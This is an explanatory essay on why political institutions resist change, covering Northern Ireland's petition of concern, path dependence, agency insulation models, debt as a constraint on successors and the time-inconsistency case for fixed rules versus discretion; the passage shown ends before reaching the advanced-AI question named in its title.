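# Why political institutions are built to resist change, and whether rules for advanced AI could be revised

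## What it means for an institution to favour the status quo

Legislatures, constitutions and treaties often contain rules that keep a policy in place after a majority has turned against it. The Northern Ireland Assembly, the region's devolved legislature, has one called the petition of concern. Once members lodge a petition against a proposal, it needs the support of 60 per cent of the members voting, including at least 40 per cent of the nationalists and 40 per cent of the unionists, according to the German broadcaster DW's *Northern Ireland votes in favor of same-sex marriage but decision vetoed* (2015). On 2 November 2015 the Assembly voted by 53 to 52 for a motion on same-sex marriage, but the motion fell because the Democratic Unionist Party had lodged a petition, which raised the number of votes needed to 63. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Marriage Equality Debate* (2015),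 the motion only called on the Executive, the region's power-sharing government, to table legislation, so passing it would have been a first step towards changing the law.

Institutional status quo bias is the tendency of decision rules to keep an existing policy even when a majority would now choose another. The term does not imply that this tendency is bad. In Northern Ireland, where two communities share power, a minority may value the petition of concern precisely because a majority cannot override it. Entrenchment is the deliberate form of this bias, in which a body makes a rule harder to change than its ordinary decisions.

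### Why political mistakes last

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, approached the subject through a debate among economists. Some argued that an inferior technology can gain an early lead and keep it because switching away becomes more expensive every year. S. J. Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1995 that markets mostly prevent this, because if a better option will be more profitable in the long run, someone can patent or finance it and collect the difference. Pierson, a political scientist, accepted that this reply has merit for firms choosing a product, but argued that politics has little equivalent to the market mechanisms it depends on.

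Political institutions usually face less competition than firms do. A badly run firm loses customers to a better one and may eventually close. A ministry or a pension law seldom has a rival, and citizens who dislike it cannot easily leave. Pierson accepts that elections and relations between states involve real competition, but he thinks poor performance has far milder consequences in politics than in a market.

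Governments also find it harder than firms to learn from their mistakes. A firm can detect many of its mistakes from prices and profits. Governments pursue several goals at once, the results of a decision may take years to appear, and voters can punish a failure only with an occasional vote that can't single out one policy. People also accept evidence that fits their existing views of politics and ignore the rest, so a mistaken explanation can persist for a long time.

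Elected officials also discount the distant future because voters will judge them soon. Pierson's example is David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, who in 1981 declined to spend political capital on the long-term finances of Social Security, the American public pension. He called them "some other guy's problem". The drawbacks of abandoning a bad policy appear at once, while the benefits tend to arrive under a later government.

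All of this would slow correction even if simple majorities decided everything. But designers also make policies and institutions hard to overturn on purpose, and Pierson gives two reasons. First, they may want to bind their successors. Rivals may soon hold office, a problem that the political scientist Terry Moe calls political uncertainty. Designers who fear this may put an agency beyond everyone's reach and, in words Pierson quotes from Moe, "purposely create structures that even they cannot control." Second, designers may want to bind themselves, because people have little reason to trust a promise that is easy to break. A monarch who gives parliament control over taxation, for example, can no longer seize his subjects' wealth at will, and the economy grows faster as a result. Political scientists call a promise of this kind a credible commitment.

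The argument that politicians have short horizons is hard to reconcile with the argument that they try to bind their successors. A politician who does not care about 2010 has little reason to go to trouble over who controls an agency then. Pierson addresses this in a footnote, suggesting that long-run uncertainty probably worries interest groups more than politicians. If so, the pressure to make a law hard to change should come mainly from the groups behind it. The problem does not arise when politicians bind themselves, because part of the gain can come immediately.

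Pierson argues from theory and does not test these claims. He compares a rather idealised market with politics as it is, and he concedes that such arguments are hard to test because a researcher must follow several variables over time in a few countries.

In another footnote, Pierson notes an exception. Because governments can coerce, they can sometimes move a whole society from one path to another, which scattered buyers and sellers could not do. His example is Britain's conversion to the metric system. A shopkeeper gains little by being the only one to switch to kilograms, but a law can make everyone switch together. Pierson warns against making much of this example, because switching costs were low and the main obstacle was coordination, which is what legal authority handles best. (The conversion is also incomplete, since British road signs still give distances in miles.) Where switching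 costs are high, he doubts that governments will often be willing or able to force a change.

### Persistence that nobody designed

A policy can also last for decades without rules designed to protect it. Pierson's main subject is path dependence, one way this happens. He uses the term narrowly, for a process in which early steps make it harder to change course later. Economists describe this as increasing returns, meaning that each step along a path makes the next step along it more attractive than the alternatives.

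He illustrates the logic with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the second rises from one half to two thirds, and after three reds in a row it is four fifths. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, one more draw shifts the share of red by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The share settles at a level that nobody could have predicted and that depends heavily on luck in the first few draws.

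In politics, four things have the same effect as the added balls. Pierson takes them from the economist W. Brian Arthur's research on technology: high set-up costs, the skill people gain by using a system, the advantage of doing what others do, and the expectation that others will keep doing it. A legislature might be free to repeal the resulting policy by a bare majority at any time, but its members leave it alone because the change would now involve more expense and disruption than they think it is worth.

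A second cause, also called status quo bias, lies in individual psychology. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave questionnaires to students at Boston University and Harvard. In one question, students imagined that they had inherited a sum of money and chose among four investments. Other students answered a version in which much of the inheritance was already in one of the four, and the cost of moving it was insignificant. Across such questions, people chose an option more often when it was the existing one. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the scenarios with two samples of a little over 300 Americans each. They found the effect again in choices about a budget, a portfolio and a job offer, but found no substantial support for it in a choice of car colour.

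Samuelson and Zeckhauser extrapolate to an election between two candidates who would otherwise split the vote evenly, and estimate that the incumbent would win 59 per cent. They offer the figure as a metaphor, not as an explanation of real elections. For the study of institutions, it matters whether a preference for the status quo comes from the members or from the decision rule. An assembly whose members all lean towards the familiar will keep old policies under simple majority rule, but it keeps them because the majority chooses them, and the rule adds no further bias towards the status quo.

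The third cause can operate even when voters are perfectly rational. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows that such voters may reject a reform that would leave most of them better off. In a version of the paper's example with 100 voters, 40 work in an industry that the reform favours, and each will gain 0.2 units of income. The other 60 work in an industry that it harms. Of these, 20 will manage to move to the favoured industry and also gain 0.2, while the remaining 40 will lose 0.2. With full information, the 60 who gain would outvote the 40 who lose, and the reform would pass.

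The sixty in the threatened industry do not know, however, which of them will make the move. Each faces one chance in three of gaining 0.2 and two chances in three of losing it:

(1/3 × 0.2) − (2/3 × 0.2) ≈ −0.067

All sixty expect to lose, so they all vote no, and the reform fails by 60 to 40. The same uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a bad reform, when a few people stand to gain a lot and everyone hopes to be one of them. But once a reform passes, voters find out whether they gained or lost, and they can repeal it. If they reject it, they never find out, so a second vote has the same result. Fernandez and Rodrik attribute the bias toward the status quo to this asymmetry.

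In a 2004 comment, also titled *Resistance to Reform*, Ciccone used their own model to show a weakness in their result. The argument assumes that a reform will lose the second vote if informed voters would have rejected it at the outset. But by then some workers have paid to change industry. They can't recover that money and their new jobs depend on the reform, so they vote to keep it. Uncertainty can therefore lead to a permanent reform that an informed electorate would never have begun, which means the bias in this model need not be against change. The worked example still describes how one vote can go wrong, but Ciccone's objection undermines the broader claim that uncertainty as such favours the old policy.

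Policy drift occurs when a rule's text stays the same but its effect changes because the world has changed. If a statute sets a fine at a fixed sum, for example, forty years of inflation can make a serious penalty trivial without any vote. A barrier to amendment does not prevent drift, and can make it worse by blocking the update that would restore the original effect.

### The devices

Designers have fairly few ways to make an institution favour the status quo. Pierson mentions the American amendment procedure, the European Union's unanimity requirements and independent central banks. The table lists other common ones.

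| Device | Obstacle for a later government | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supermajorities | A bare majority is too few | Amending the US Constitution takes two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states |
| Independent agencies | Ministers cannot give orders on the policy | Central banks that set interest rates without government instruction |
| Fixed terms | The old government's appointees stay on | Fourteen-year terms for governors of the US Federal Reserve |
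| Detailed statutes | Officials have little room to reinterpret | The US Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 wrote a 90 per cent cut in major car pollutants into law |
| Debt | Interest and repayment have first claim on revenue | Britain finished redeeming its First World War bonds only in 2015 |
| Treaties | Other states must agree, or the country must withdraw | EU member states can amend the founding treaties only by unanimity |
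| Benefits that create defenders | Beneficiaries resist repeal | Turkish business came to defend the trade opening of the 1980s, which it had opposed |

These devices work in different ways. A supermajority rule is entrenchment in the strict sense. An independent agency or a fixed term insulates a policy from the direct control of elected officials, although an ordinary law may still be enough to abolish the agency. Debt and benefits leave the voting rule unchanged but increase the losses that would come from using it to change policy.

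A policy can last because the people it benefits defend it, whether or not anyone planned this. Fernandez and Rodrik report that in Taiwan, South Korea and Chile, as in Turkey, authoritarian governments imposed trade reform against the wishes of business, which later became its staunchest defender. A government that foresees such a turn can deliberately choose a policy whose beneficiaries will fight for it. Thirty years later, the policy would have real support, but the original designers would have created that support. Whether somebody planned a policy's survival is therefore a separate question from whether a barrier now keeps it alive.

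### Telling a barrier from continued support

Showing that a barrier kept a policy in place requires evidence that the same people would have changed it under their ordinary rule. Northern Ireland comes unusually close to providing this evidence because its Assembly voted on the question five times in about three years. The International Bar Association's *Northern Ireland* gives the first four results as 45 to 50 in October 2012, 42 to 53 in April 2013, 43 to 51 in April 2014 and 47 to 49 in April 2015. More members opposed the change than supported it each time, so a petition of concern made no difference. In November 2015, seven months later, the barrier alone kept the law in place for the first time.

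The main barrier in the November vote was the requirement for support from 40 per cent of the unionists voting. BuzzFeed News' *Northern Ireland Blocks Same-Sex Marriage For The Fifth Time* (2015) counts 41 nationalists, four unionists and eight others among the 53 members in favour. Another ten nationalist votes would have met a threshold of 63, but four unionists were far short of 40 per cent.

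Even so, a majority of one is weak evidence of what members wanted. The Irish Times' *DUP uses veto to scupper same sex marriage vote* reports that Mike Nesbitt, the leader of the Ulster Unionist Party, abstained. One more vote against would have produced a tie. Members also vote differently when they know that a result cannot take effect. Some may support a doomed motion to please constituents, and others may not bother to oppose it.

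The American attempt to abolish the Electoral College, the body of electors that formally chooses the president, is a less direct test, but the margins were wider. In September 1969 the House of Representatives approved a constitutional amendment by 338 to 70, and a 1968 Gallup poll had found 80 per cent of Americans in favour of electing the president directly, as Becky Little recounts for History.com. President Nixon also backed the amendment, as the congressman Jamie Raskin (2020) reminded the House in *Recognizing the 50th Anniversary of the Defeat of Abolishing the Electoral College*. In the Senate, opponents filibustered, prolonging debate to prevent a vote. The U.S. Senate's list of motions to end debate shows two attempts in September 1970. Senators voted 54 to 36 and 53 to 34 in favour, about 60 per cent each time, but the Senate then required two-thirds.

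Those were votes on closing the debate, and a senator could want a decision without supporting the amendment. Even if every senator who voted to close the debate did support it, 60 per cent was short of the two-thirds it needed in the Senate, and the states would still have had to ratify it. The figures are fairly good evidence that a simple majority in each house was ready to proceed in 1969 and 1970. They cannot explain why the Electoral College survived the next fifty years, because opinion in Congress may have moved in either direction since.

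It is hardest to tell whether an institution favours the status quo when no vote takes place. When everyone knows that a proposal cannot reach the threshold, nobody introduces it, and the record looks the same as it would if people were content. Researchers must then turn to opinion polls, to what happens after a threshold is lowered, or to comparable bodies that decide the same question by simple majority. The last comparison can easily mislead, since a country may have adopted a high threshold because its people were already divided in ways that make change difficult.

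## Models of binding a rival who may govern next

When an interest group persuades Congress to create an agency, the next government inherits that agency and may redirect or underfund it. Moe developed his idea of political uncertainty into a theory of American bureaucracy in 1989 and 1990. He argued that this uncertainty often leads groups to give their own agencies designs they know are inefficient.

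Moe puts interest groups at the centre because he thinks legislators mostly supply the structures that groups ask for, while presidents want a bureaucracy they can direct as a whole. Suppose a consumer group wins a law on product safety. The group can't foresee every dangerous product, so if it expected to keep its influence, it would want the agency to hire experts with similar aims and leave most decisions to them. But a hostile government could appoint a new head who used the same freedom to do nothing. The group therefore gives up some flexibility at the outset to protect the agency from interference. Wikisum's *Moe*, student notes on the 1989 chapter, lists ways to do this. The group can write the agency's mandate and procedures into the statute in detail, favour professionals who will resist interference, and keep political appointees few. It can also oppose formal oversight, find the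 agency a safe place within the government, and make it reach decisions through court-like procedures.

These constraints also bind the agency's supporters, because a statute that stops a hostile official from weakening a safety standard also stops a sympathetic one from updating it. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001) quotes Moe's observation that the resulting structures "appear strange and incongruous" by almost any reasonable standard of effective organisation.

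A new majority could in principle repeal the protections too. Moe argues that opponents can seldom do this in the United States, because passing any law, including a repeal, requires the consent of so many bodies. Moe and Caldwell concluded in 1994 that the same strategy fails in a parliamentary system, where one majority can pass a law and the next can repeal it.

Opponents also help shape the original design, because the winners usually need some of their votes. In Moe's account, they use this influence to weaken the agency, for example by demanding rights to appeal and delay its decisions. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates American workplaces, had both problems. Unions feared later governments and inserted awkward provisions to force the agency to act, while business obtained a fragmented organisation with a separate research institute.

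The theory is hard to test by looking at an agency's structure alone, because cumbersome procedures may come from supporters who wanted the agency to survive or from opponents who wanted it to fail. A more informative test would compare groups that expected to stay in power with groups that expected to lose it. If both burdened their agencies equally heavily, political uncertainty could not explain the burdens.

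### Protecting a bargain from the people who made it

Detailed procedures can also help politicians who do not fear losing office. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and colleagues, 1989) treats an agency's structure as an advance agreement among the legislators and the president who enact the law. Each will later be tempted to push the agency towards policies outside the bargain, so all of them can gain by limiting what each can do.

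Suppose the House wants factories to cut their emissions by 30 per cent, the Senate wants 60, and they settle on 45. If the agency then demands 55, the House will want to correct it, but the Senate will refuse because it prefers 55 to 45. The bargain has failed even though everyone who made it is still in office. McCubbins and his colleagues use air pollution control as their case study of why legislating after the event is unreliable, and conclude that politicians must constrain an agency beforehand.

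Their 1987 article explained how procedures can do this. According to Wikisum's notes on it, Congress and the president can require an agency to collect and publish politically relevant information, which makes the threat of sanctions more effective. Constituents and courts then bear part of the cost of enforcement. In the emissions example, requiring the agency to publish its evidence for a new standard would warn manufacturers in time to complain to the House or sue.

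Horn and Shepsle, in a commentary printed with the 1989 article, replied that the parties to a bargain must also worry about later coalitions. Moe objected that McCubbins and his colleagues described the agreement among the winners and neglected the losers, who never agreed to anything. In a 1990 article, summarised in Wikisum's *Moe*, he wrote that political institutions are also "weapons of coercion and redistribution". The two sides later moved closer together. *The Political Economy of Law*, a survey of the field by McCubbins, Noll and Weingast under the joint pen name McNollgast, describes procedures as a way to shape the decisions of future elected officials as well as those of agencies and courts.

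The two theories still explain the same devices differently, and their predictions differ in two cases. In the first, a party controls the House, the Senate and the presidency, is united on policy, and expects to lose the next election. Moe would expect it to insulate its agencies heavily. McCubbins and his colleagues would expect fairly loose procedures, because the enacting parties have little disagreement to guard against, although an agency with views of its own might still need watching. In the second, government is divided and its members all feel safe in their seats, so the predictions are reversed. Strict procedures in the first case and loose ones in the second would support Moe, and the opposite pattern would count against him.

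### When insulation is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows when a group that reasons as Moe supposes should insulate its programme. Suppose the programme is worth 10 to the group in each term it governs, and nothing in each term its rival governs, because the rival shuts it down. An insulated version is worth only 6, because its rules are rigid, but it is worth that in every term, whoever governs. The group is in office now and considers the four terms after this one, with the same chance *p* of governing in each.

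Insulated version: 5 × 6 = 30

Flexible version: 10 + (4 × 10 × *p*) = 10 + 40*p*

Insulation is the better choice if 30 is greater than 10 + 40*p*, that is, if *p* is below 0.5. A group with a 30 per cent chance of winning each election expects 22 from the flexible version, so it should insulate. A group with a 70 per cent chance expects 38, so it should choose the flexible version.

The answer depends on how far ahead the group looks. If it considers only one later term, the insulated version is worth 12 and the flexible one is worth 10 + 10*p*, so the group should insulate the agency only if *p* is below 0.2. This fits Pierson's suggestion that interest groups have more reason than politicians to worry about the distant future. A senator thinking about one election would leave the agency flexible in many cases where a trade union or an environmental group would insulate it.

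The example also assumes that the group can restart its programme whenever it returns to office. If one closure is final, the flexible version is much riskier, and the group should insulate whenever *p* is below about 0.74. Imperfect insulation has the opposite effect. If the rival can shut down even the insulated version in half of the terms it governs, the threshold falls to about 0.29. A group should therefore insulate its programme only if it has good reason to think the insulation will last.

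A group that is almost certain to lose has the strongest reason to insulate its policies. At *p* = 0.1 the flexible version is worth only 14, yet there is very little uncertainty about who will govern. De Figueiredo based his revision of Moe on this distinction. He defined political uncertainty as greatest when each side has an even chance of winning, and argued that Moe had confused it with weakness. Moe's two main examples, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, both came from groups that had rarely held power and could not expect to hold it for long. De Figueiredo acknowledges that the dispute is partly about words. If uncertainty means a high chance of losing, his results support Moe's intuition.

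### How evenly matched rivals can keep a truce

The rival also has programmes it would like to protect, so each side might leave the other's alone if it expects the same in return. The calculation above leaves out this possibility because it treats the rival as a fixed danger. De Figueiredo first studies the possibility where insulation is unavailable, as in a parliamentary system with few veto points (stages at which someone can block a law).

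Two groups, A and B, play the same game term after term. In each term A governs with probability γ and B with probability 1 − γ. Whoever governs enacts its own programme and decides whether to overturn the other's. A programme that operates alone is worth 1 to its creator and 0 to the rival. If both operate, each group receives β, a number between 0 and 1. The groups value a benefit one term from now at δ times its value today, where δ is less than 1.

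Suppose that each group leaves its rival's programme in place until the rival first breaks the truce, and then overturns that programme at every opportunity for ever. If A breaks the truce while in office, it receives 1 immediately. In later terms it receives 1 when it governs and nothing when B does. Its total is:

1 + δγ/(1 − δ)

If A keeps the truce, it receives β in every term, which adds up to β/(1 − δ). A therefore keeps the truce if

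β > 1 − δ + δγ

B faces the same choice with 1 − γ in place of γ. Suppose δ = 0.9. If each side has an even chance of governing, both keep the truce as long as β is above 0.55. If A governs 80 per cent of the time, B keeps the truce when β is above 0.28, but A needs β to be at least 0.82, because it has little to fear from retaliation by a rival that is seldom in office. The truce needs both sides, so in this case it usually fails.

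This explains why groups in systems with few veto points are most likely to cooperate "when political uncertainty is greatest", as the published abstract of *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo 2002) puts it. Cooperation depends on each side expecting to be out of office fairly often, and the uncertainty itself does not help. A footnote in the working paper compares an even chance in every election with a system in which the two sides take turns. With δ = 0.9, taking turns lowers the necessary β from 0.55 to about 0.53, because under random elections a group that breaks the truce might win several times in a row and escape punishment for years.

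The truce also requires gains from cooperation. If β is below one half, the two programmes together are worth less than one alone, and no amount of patience will sustain the truce. De Figueiredo gives several reasons why β might be higher. A policy may work better if it does not change after each election, or the groups may care most about different things, so that each can concede what matters less to it. Even if they disagree over a single number, such as a tariff rate, two groups that strongly dislike extremes may both prefer a steady compromise to alternating between them.

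He also considers a system in which a group must control several institutions at once to change policy. A truce is then harder to sustain, because an old policy survives periods of divided control. This favours the side that wins more often and gives it even less reason to compromise. Cooperation is still easiest when the sides are evenly matched.

A test of this model should count reversals per change of government. A country dominated by one party may have few reversals because its government seldom changes, even if the parties don't respect each other's work. The model would be weakened if, in parliamentary systems, new governments reversed their predecessors' policies as often where power was evenly balanced as where one side usually won. Researchers would also have to account for the possibility that close competition makes parties more moderate, since moderate parties have less to overturn.

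### Who insulates when the option exists

De Figueiredo then adds insulation to the game. When a group first takes office, it can make its programme permanent, but doing so reduces the programme's value to a fraction α of what it would otherwise be. In the example above, the value fell from 10 to 6, so α is 0.6. If insulation reduces the value very little, both groups use it, and if it reduces the value a great deal, neither does. In between, only the group less likely to govern insulates.

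A numerical example from his formulas shows how wide that middle range can be. Suppose δ is 0.9 and β is 0.5, so that a truce brings no gain. If one group governs 80 per cent of the time, the weaker group insulates its programmes whenever an insulated programme keeps more than about 44 per cent of its value. The stronger group does so only when the programme keeps more than about 86 per cent. If the programme keeps 60 per cent (α = 0.6), only the weaker group would insulate.

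If each group has an even chance of governing, it is stable for both to insulate their programmes when α is above about 0.59, and for neither to do so when α is below about 0.71. At values in between, such as 0.6, either can happen, depending on what each group expects the other to do. Expectations matter because a rival's permanent programme reduces the value of a group's own programme even while that group is in office, so the group sacrifices less by insulating its own. Two evenly matched parties could therefore each end up with a rigid agency because the other has one.

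The published abstract states the results with fewer qualifications. It reports that where there are many veto points, "only electorally weak groups will insulate" their policies, and that because the conditions for insulation are rare, electoral competition is not a primary cause of bureaucratic inefficiency. The first claim holds when insulation is moderately costly. The second depends on a further assumption, stated in the working paper, that groups create agencies at an even rate over time. If weak groups rush to create agencies during their few years in office, insulated agencies could be common.

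De Figueiredo illustrates the argument with American tariffs. Republicans controlled both houses in 18 of the 30 Congresses between 1871 and 1931, and Democrats in only five. Democrats cut tariffs in 1894 and 1913, but Republicans raised them again in 1897 and 1922. After returning to power, Democrats passed the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934, which moved much of the control over tariffs from Congress to the president. Presidents answer to the whole country and tend to favour freer trade than Congress does, so the change gave lower tariffs some protection against a later Republican majority. The dominant Republicans had made no similar effort to protect their high tariffs.

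The episode fits his model fairly well, but he chose it as an illustration, and his own list includes a tariff reduction by a Republican government in 1909, which does not fit the story of alternating parties. His other case, the regulation of radio, is less useful for choosing between theories. Broadcasters faced little organised opposition in 1927, and Congress gave the new Federal Radio Commission wide discretion to act in the public interest. This is what de Figueiredo expects of a group with no fear of losing power. But listeners and broadcasters also wanted much the same thing, so McCubbins and his colleagues would expect a loose statute too.

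The insulation model would clearly fail if dominant groups regularly accepted large losses of effectiveness to protect programmes they could expect to restore themselves. The model also assumes that everyone knows the costs and the chances of winning. A party that wrongly believes it is about to lose power for a generation will behave like a weak one, so researchers need evidence of what politicians expected at the time, as well as the later election results.

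### Insulation that improves an agency

Moe and de Figueiredo both assume that insulation makes an agency work worse. In Mueller's model (*Insulation or Patronage*, 2015), it makes the agency work better by changing how officials are recruited. A neutral commission appoints the most competent candidate, whereas under patronage the politician in office appoints officials.

Whether politicians or a neutral commission fill a post affects which skills candidates acquire. In Mueller's model, one official from each of two groups prepares for a single post by specialising either in providing public goods or in extracting benefits for their own group at the other's expense. If these benefits are large enough, politicians appoint their own side's candidate regardless of competence. The candidates know this, so they learn to extract benefits. Under a neutral commission, they have to compete on competence.

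Suppose an official succeeds with probability 0.8 at the task they specialised in and 0.2 at the other. Suppose also that a public good is worth 1 to everyone, and that successful extraction transfers 1.5 from one group to the other. Under patronage, a group can expect 1.4 if its own politician makes the appointment and −1 if the rival does. Under insulation, each candidate has an even chance of getting the post, and each group can expect 0.8. An incumbent with a chance *p* of staying in office therefore prefers insulation if 0.8 > 2.4*p* − 1, which means *p* must be below 0.75.

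In Mueller's model, an incumbent with a 60 per cent chance of re-election would insulate the agency, whereas in the earlier example the same incumbent would leave it flexible. Insulation in Mueller's model both protects the incumbent from the rival's appointees and provides a more competent official, so the incumbent gives up nothing by choosing it. The opposition also prefers insulation, whereas Moe expects the opposition to try to expose the agency to political control.

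Mueller's argument is most convincing for rules on hiring and promotion, and has much less bearing on statutes that prescribe every step of a decision. It would fail if officials chosen by neutral commissions were no more competent than political appointees, or if incumbents facing close competition were no more willing than secure ones to give up control of appointments. A fair test of Moe must also separate these two types of insulation. A professional civil service and a hundred pages of mandatory procedure both limit what the next minister can do, but there is no reason to expect them to affect performance in the same way.

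### Debt as a constraint on the next government

A government can also restrict its successor by borrowing. Debt leaves the next government with less money for its own programmes, though it does not protect any particular existing one. Unlike insulation, borrowing also gives the current government money to spend immediately, so even a politician who cares little about the distant future may leave behind a large constraint.

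Torsten Persson and Lars Svensson (1989), in *Why a Stubborn Conservative Would Run a Deficit*, studied a government that wants low public spending and knows its successor will want to spend more. The successor will have to tax people both to repay the debt it inherits and to fund its programmes. Because taxes do more economic damage as they rise, it will respond to a larger debt partly by spending less. The conservative government can therefore use borrowing to bring later spending closer to the level it prefers, without passing a law to limit it.

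A conservative government that expects a higher-spending successor also has a reason to borrow less. The successor's spending will raise taxes, and spreading the increase over both periods by collecting more tax now does less damage. A conservative that cares mainly about the damage from taxes will therefore borrow less than it would if it were staying in office. Only one that cares strongly enough about holding down public spending will borrow more, hence the "stubborn conservative" in the paper's title. By the same reasoning, a stubborn supporter of high spending who expects a conservative successor will leave less debt, to make it cheaper for the successor to spend.

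In *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt* (1990), Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini assumed instead that parties disagree about what the government should spend money on. Suppose one party values only defence and the other only welfare. The defence party borrows 10 today and spends it on the army, and the government must repay 10 (ignoring interest) in the next term. If the defence party is still in office, it will have to cut defence by 10, but if the welfare party has replaced it, the cut will fall on welfare, which the defence party does not value. If its chance of staying in office is *p*, the defence party therefore expects to lose only 10*p*, or 5 at even odds, in return for the 10 it gains now.

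The party limits its borrowing because each further sum spent on the army is worth less than the one before. But it borrows more than it would if it were sure of staying in power, and more still as its chance of re-election falls or the parties' priorities move further apart. The welfare party has the same incentive, so both parties may run up debts that neither would choose if it governed permanently.

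The two papers can make opposite predictions about a government that expects to lose. If the government is conservative, Alesina and Tabellini expect it to borrow more than it would if it were secure. Persson and Svensson expect this only if it is stubborn, and expect a milder conservative to borrow less. If a stubborn party of high spending expects a conservative successor, Persson and Svensson predict that it will borrow less, while Alesina and Tabellini predict that it will borrow more.

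Both models work only if later governments repay the debt they inherit. The debt would not constrain a successor that could default with little penalty or keep borrowing indefinitely. Evidence that governments regularly do either, without cutting their programmes, would undermine both explanations.

A rise in debt shortly before a government loses office is weak support for either paper, because governments also borrow to please voters or to get through a recession. A better test compares governments with similar preferences but different chances of losing. Persson and Svensson predict that high-spending governments will borrow less when a conservative victory becomes more likely, while Alesina and Tabellini predict that they will borrow more. Higher borrowing would favour Alesina and Tabellini only if the same economic trouble did not cause both the borrowing and the expected defeat.

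## Models of binding oneself in order to be believed

A government can leave its successor a debt only if somebody will lend to it. Suppose a king wants to borrow 100 to build a harbour that will bring in 130, and offers to repay 110. Once the harbour is open, he will be 110 better off if he doesn't repay, and nobody in the kingdom can make him. Lenders foresee this and refuse, so the king misses a profit of 20. If he first gave a court the power to collect the debt, he would get the loan. Giving up the option to default is therefore worth 20 to him, even though he would prefer to default once the debt is due.

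The economic historian Douglass North's *Institutions and Credible Commitment* applies this reasoning to everything a ruler might seize. As in Pierson's example of a monarch who gives up control over taxation, restraint makes the country richer, and the ruler can share in the gain. But his subjects must believe the restraint will last, and a war can make any ruler prefer to take the money now. England after 1688, the subject of North and Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), is the usual historical example.

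In Moe's theory, a group restricts an agency because it fears what someone else will do in office. The king has no rival, but lenders still distrust him because he himself will want to break his promise once he has the money, even though his aims will not have changed.

### Time inconsistency

Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the policy that is best to announce today is no longer best to carry out tomorrow. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates it with houses on a flood plain. A government wants nobody to build there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once there are enough houses, the government will find it worthwhile to protect them. So they build, and the army's engineers then build the dams. A law against building on the plain would have avoided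 the expense.

Patents raise the same difficulty. Once a company has invented something, the public gains most if anyone may copy it, but if a government were known to cancel patents, companies would soon produce few inventions. Kydland and Prescott pointed out that hardly anyone would recommend cancelling patents, yet economists routinely gave governments equivalent advice about inflation and unemployment.

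Their argument holds even if politicians are sensible and far-sighted. At each date the government correctly weighs all the later effects of its choice, but it can no longer influence what people did earlier because they expected that choice. The argument also doesn't require political conflict. As Stokey (2003) noted in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, the problem arises even in a society of identical households.

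A government that wants more employment is tempted to create surprise inflation because employers and workers agree wages in advance. If prices then rise faster than both sides expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people. But workers who understand the government's motives will ask for higher wages to begin with, and the country ends up with more inflation and no extra jobs. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, described a further temptation, closer to the king's. Unexpected inflation reduces the real value of government debt. They calculated that, with American public debt at about $1 trillion in 1981, each extra 1 per cent of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government.

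### A fixed rule compared with discretion

A simple version of these models shows both what a government gains by binding itself and what it gives up. Let π stand for inflation, πᵉ for the inflation people expected when they agreed their wages, and *y* for output, measured from its normal level:

*y* = π − πᵉ + ε

Here ε is a shock that nobody can foresee, such as a failed harvest. It is zero on average and has variance σ², which measures how large the shocks tend to be. The government would like no inflation and an output of *k* above normal. Its loss is

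π² + (*y* − *k*)²

so missing either target by twice as much does four times the harm. People form their expectations first, then the shock arrives, and the government chooses inflation last.

Under discretion, the government takes πᵉ as given and picks the inflation rate with the smallest loss:

π = (πᵉ + *k* − ε)/2

People know it will do this. Since the average shock is zero, they expect πᵉ = (πᵉ + *k*)/2, which means πᵉ = *k*. Actual inflation is then *k* − ε/2, and output is ε/2. On average, inflation is *k* and output is no higher, but the government halves the effect of each shock on output.

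Expected loss under discretion: 2*k*² + σ²/2

Suppose a law fixes inflation at zero and the government cannot break it. People then expect zero inflation, and output equals ε because nothing softens the shock.

Expected loss under the fixed rule: *k*² + σ²

The rule removes the loss of *k*² from needless inflation but adds a loss of σ²/2 from shocks that the government can no longer soften. It is better than discretion only if σ² is below 2*k*².

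If *k* is 2, the threshold is 8. In a calm economy with σ² = 2, the expected loss is 6 under the rule and 9 under discretion, so the government should bind itself. In a turbulent economy with σ² = 12, the expected loss is 16 under the rule and 14 under discretion, so the government should keep its discretion. Binding loses value as unforeseen change grows. A stronger temptation, represented by a larger *k*, raises the threshold and makes a rule worth keeping through bigger shocks.

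This result does not depend on the particular loss function. Barro and Gordon used a different function, in which the benefit of surprise inflation varies from year to year. Their formulas imply that a fixed rule of zero inflation is better than discretion only if the variance of that benefit is smaller than the square of its average.

If the law could state in advance how to respond to every shock, the expected loss would be lower than under discretion, however large the shocks. In the example, the law would set inflation at −ε/2. People would still expect zero inflation on average, the government would still halve each shock, and the expected loss would be *k*² + σ²/2. The damage in the turbulent case therefore comes from changes that the drafters could not write into the rule. Drafters also have a reason to leave some changes out. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules to be simple so that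 everyone could see when a policymaker broke one, and a simple rule covers fewer circumstances.

A detailed rule also brings back some of the original temptation. In good years, when ε is positive, it requires falling prices, which do harm at the time and seem to achieve nothing. Barro and Gordon found the same problem in their own ideal rule. By accepting unexpectedly low inflation in ordinary times, the government earns the trust that lets it use surprise inflation in an emergency. But each time the rule requires that low inflation, the government would rather not deliver it.

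### Keeping some ability to respond

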